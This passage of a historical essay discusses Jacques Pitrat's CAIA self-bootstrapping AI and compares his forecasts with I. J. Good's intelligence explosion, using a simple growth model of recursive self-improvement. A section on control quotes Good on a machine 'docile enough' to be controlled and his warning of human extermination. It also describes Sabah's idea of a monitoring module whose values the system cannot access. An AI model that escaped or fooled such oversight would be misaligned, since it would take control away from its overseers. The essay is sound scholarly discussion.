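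Compilation was probably the easier place to start because success is easy to recognise. A new version is better if it gives the same answers in less time. A new rule or concept may turn out to be useful only much later and on other problems, so a system needs a lot of knowledge to tell which discoveries to keep. CAIA had some of this knowledge, since it could rate the problems it invented, but Pitrat still had to interpret its experiments.

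His way of working also made the bootstrap hard for anyone else to continue. MACISTE's groups of rules had no description of their purpose. Starynkevitch printed one group with the C code it produced, and admitted he had no idea what the group did. He was not sure that a year of full-time study would let him contribute to the system, and thought a newcomer might need its whole version history to understand it.

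By March 2020, a few months after Pitrat's death, Starynkevitch was working with two contributors in India on a possible successor to CAIA called RefPerSys. He pictures its development as a staircase, in which each new feature helps to generate the next version and the developers then add another feature to that version. But they wrote new code in another language, C++, instead of continuing from CAIA. Rules, compiled meta-rules and the generation of most of the program's own code were still future work. Starynkevitch and Chakravarti (2021) still described RefPerSys as a potential successor in *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat*.

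## What Pitrat expected, compared with Good's intelligence explosion and with events

Pitrat forecast "a very long-term future" in a passage of his 1995 *Quaderni* article that Porcheron quotes. He hoped to gather enough metaknowledge to arrive at systems that could improve themselves. He expected progress to be slow at first, but each advance would speed up later ones, and AI would eventually do most of the work of building its own final state.

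Pitrat predicted only part of this. He wrote "we hope" about gathering the metaknowledge and "our aim" about AI doing most of the work. He was firm about the acceleration, but gave no rate or date.

Pitrat gave a time scale much later, in 2018. For the hundredth issue of its bulletin, published that April, the French AI association (AfIA) asked leading French researchers how they saw their fields developing over the next ten years. *Bulletin No 100* contains eleven replies, including Pitrat's "N'oublions pas l'IA forte !" ("Let's not forget strong AI!"). Strong AI here means systems that perform at least as well as people wherever intelligence is useful. According to Sabah, Pitrat took a 100-year view. That figure probably echoes the issue number and is not a careful estimate, but he plainly meant a time long after his death.

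Yseop reports the same outlook from the seminar. Pitrat knew he would not see the project finished. He thought the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and keeps improving itself, was still very far off, so he wanted researchers to also work on "quick wins" such as deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Porcheron compares Pitrat's forecast to a famous one by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's team on the Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. He writes that Pitrat's words echo Good's thirty years later. The comparison appears to be Porcheron's own, since the passages he quotes from Pitrat don't mention Good.

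Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

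Good's explosion starts from a machine that is already far above humans, and he assumed that people could build it. He thought they would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and most of his paper develops a theory of how the brain works. Pitrat doubted that people could build such a machine without AI's help, so his process starts with a weak program and a human partner. He thought self-improvement was necessary to reach the level at which Good's explosion begins.

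The two ideas are compatible. If Pitrat's bootstrap worked, it would eventually produce a machine that meets Good's definition, and Good's argument would apply from there. An earlier version of Good's argument, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), is even closer to Pitrat's. Good wrote only that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design a better one. A machine might be good enough for that while still being worse than people at most things. In the 1965 paper, Good also described the division of strengths that Pitrat later built his method on, with machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people more imaginative.

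Good and Pitrat disagreed most about timing. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. Pitrat was still working on the early stages of his bootstrap when the century ended.

### Speeding up without exploding

Pitrat's claim that each advance speeds up the next is weaker than it sounds. A simple formula shows why, though it is only an illustration and comes from neither Pitrat nor Good. Suppose that a single number, I, could measure how good an AI system is at AI research, and that it grows according to

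dI/dt = r·I^p

Here dI/dt is the speed of improvement, r is a positive constant, and p sets how strongly a better system speeds up its own improvement. If p is 0, a better system improves no faster than a worse one. If p is above 0, the speed rises with I, which is all Pitrat claimed. The table shows how long each doubling of I takes if I starts at 1 and r is 0.1 per year.

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth |
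|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Constant speed |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Rising speed, but slower doublings |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | No upper bound as year 10 approaches |

When p is 0.5, each year brings a larger gain than the last, but each doubling takes longer. The formula reaches infinite capability in a finite time only if p is above 1. No real system could become infinitely capable, so something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would slow the growth first.

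Good needed much more than a p above 0. A fast exponential might be enough to leave people far behind, but his argument does not establish even that. It shows that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or how much harder the next improvement would be. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as the main open question. He compares it to a nuclear pile, where the growth of the reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Below one, the reaction dies out. In the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, the figure was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The corresponding quantity for AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The physicist Enrico Fermi calculated the figure for the pile in advance, but nobody could do the same for AI.

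Pitrat's bootstrap also includes a person, whose steady contribution, h, can be added to give dI/dt = h + r·I^p. While I is small, h makes up nearly all of the sum, and progress looks like one researcher working at a constant pace, as it roughly does in CAIA's history. Pitrat could fairly say that he had predicted a slow start, but a system whose r was practically zero would have the same history and would never accelerate.

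### Walsh's and Ganascia's doubts

The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives reasons to doubt the acceleration itself in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), which Porcheron lists among the contributions to the debate. Walsh points out that AI research often yields large gains at first and much smaller ones later. Suppose each new generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before. The system can then improve forever without exceeding double its original intelligence. This outcome is more pessimistic than any in the table, where I eventually passes every level even when p is 0.

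Walsh also distinguishes between being good at a task and being good at *getting better* at it. A program can learn to play excellent chess without becoming any better at learning. Good's definition partly avoids this problem, since his machine surpasses people at everything, including designing machines. Pitrat had to address it because his starting system would surpass people at very little. He made self-improvement one of the problems that the system solves with its ordinary methods, which is why he cared so much about metaknowledge that applies to itself. This is a good solution in principle, but he never found the metaknowledge that would have started the process.

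*Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017) criticizes predictions of a singularity, many of which extrapolate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia objects that the trend need not continue and that faster computers are not necessarily more intelligent. These objections have little bearing on Pitrat, who expected progress from better knowledge and worked on an ordinary PC. Ganascia also doubts that machines are autonomous, since a machine that learns still pursues goals that people have set for it. This doubt is more relevant to Pitrat, because although CAIA chose its own tasks, he had supplied the standards by which it judged them.

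### Who keeps the machine under control

Good attached a condition to his "last invention", that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Porcheron's French version, which has a machine docile enough to obey people constantly, omits the idea that the machine would help people control it. Good expected people to need that help, much as Pitrat expected them to need AI's help to build AI. But people would have to trust the machine's advice before they had it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences of his argument.

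Good had been blunter in 1959, writing that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

The tributes to Pitrat record no comparable warning from him. Porcheron refers readers to Pitrat's blog for his opinion of the singularity but does not report it. The closest is Sabah's account of Pitrat's ideas on "moral conscience" in machines, where it is often hard to tell Pitrat's views from Sabah's own. Pitrat used the term for a system's ability to judge whether its decisions, including its choice of goals, are good or bad. Sabah explains that nobody can foresee everything an increasingly autonomous program will do, so the program needs a robust module that monitors the rest of it, with fixed values and general principles that delay or forbid dangerous operations.

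Sabah's example of a dangerous operation is permanently deleting parts of the program that took a lot of work to create and had long been effective, which is mainly a danger to the program, not to people. He adds that the machine's values may differ from human ones, and that the system should have no access to its own values. But this restriction would be awkward in a reflexive system, which Pitrat wanted to be able to examine and improve all of its own workings. Sabah left the matter open at the tribute day in March 2020, when he put "validation and control" on a slide with a question mark.

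### The route Pitrat did not take

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, not systems built from rules and metaknowledge. Their builders start by setting a network's numerical weights to random values. A training program then gives the network a piece of text, for example, and has it predict the next word. The program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network has learned a great deal that nobody wrote down and nobody can simply read off from the weights.

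Good did better than Pitrat here. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to work on many things in parallel. Pitrat had also favoured networks in 1962, before he turned to symbolic methods. Quinqueton, whose field is machine learning, recalls that both approaches to learning existed in the 1980s, and that a drawback of networks was already that people could not extract what the networks had learned. In 2021 he suspected that the dominance of networks was a temporary effect of society's demand for immediate results, but five years later there is little sign that it is temporary.

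People managed without Pitrat's bootstrap. They designed the networks and wrote the training programs with ordinary software tools, and for most of that time no AI system took over any significant part of their thinking. Pitrat had good reasons to believe that people could not write down an expert's knowledge, but much weaker reasons to believe that they could not write a program good enough to learn it, and they later wrote one. People got much further alone than he thought likely, though this does not refute his thesis outright, because it was about machines *more* intelligent than people.

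Porcheron draws a friendlier conclusion. He sees neural networks as another field in which Pitrat's ideas apply, and his example is AlphaGo Zero, the program with which the company DeepMind reached the top level in the board game Go in 2017. It started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself:

1. A network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
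3. The training program adjusts the network to match the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games.
4. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger.

This is a real bootstrap, since each version helps produce a better one. Its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess and shogi. Dormoy seems to have had a similar thought at the tribute day, where he listed machine learning first under his slogan "programming is too hard", with Go as the example.

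The comparison fits Pitrat's reply to Dreyfus very well, because he called there for programs that discover the knowledge people cannot supply. It fits his later thesis less well, because although training is a form of machine help in building AI, Pitrat wanted machines to help with the research itself. AlphaGo Zero's human designers wrote its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so the program became better at Go but no better at learning. The result of a Go game is also clear as soon as it ends, whereas it may take months to find out whether a new idea in AI research works.

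### AI systems that help with AI research

By 2026, AI systems were giving researchers some of the help Pitrat thought they needed. Researchers used language models, neural networks trained on text, to write and correct code, run experiments and analyse the results. This partly matches Pitrat's expectation that programs would be better at experiments and people better at new concepts.

The working arrangement resembles the fourth stage of his bootstrap, in which a person and a system develop new versions together and the person hands over one task after another. It arrived within a decade after he made his 100-year forecast, and without the kind of reflexivity he thought necessary. A language model can read and rewrite the programs that train its successors, and can run experiments on them, but it cannot read its own knowledge as CAIA could, because that knowledge is in the weights.

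It is harder to establish whether each advance now speeds up the next, as Pitrat predicted. The amount of code produced is a poor measure of research, as CAIA's half a million generated lines showed. AI companies have also been spending far more on chips, which would have sped up progress even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. Estimating p would require separating the effect of AI's help from that of the extra chips, for example by comparing how quickly similar teams improve a model with and without AI's help on the same computing budget.
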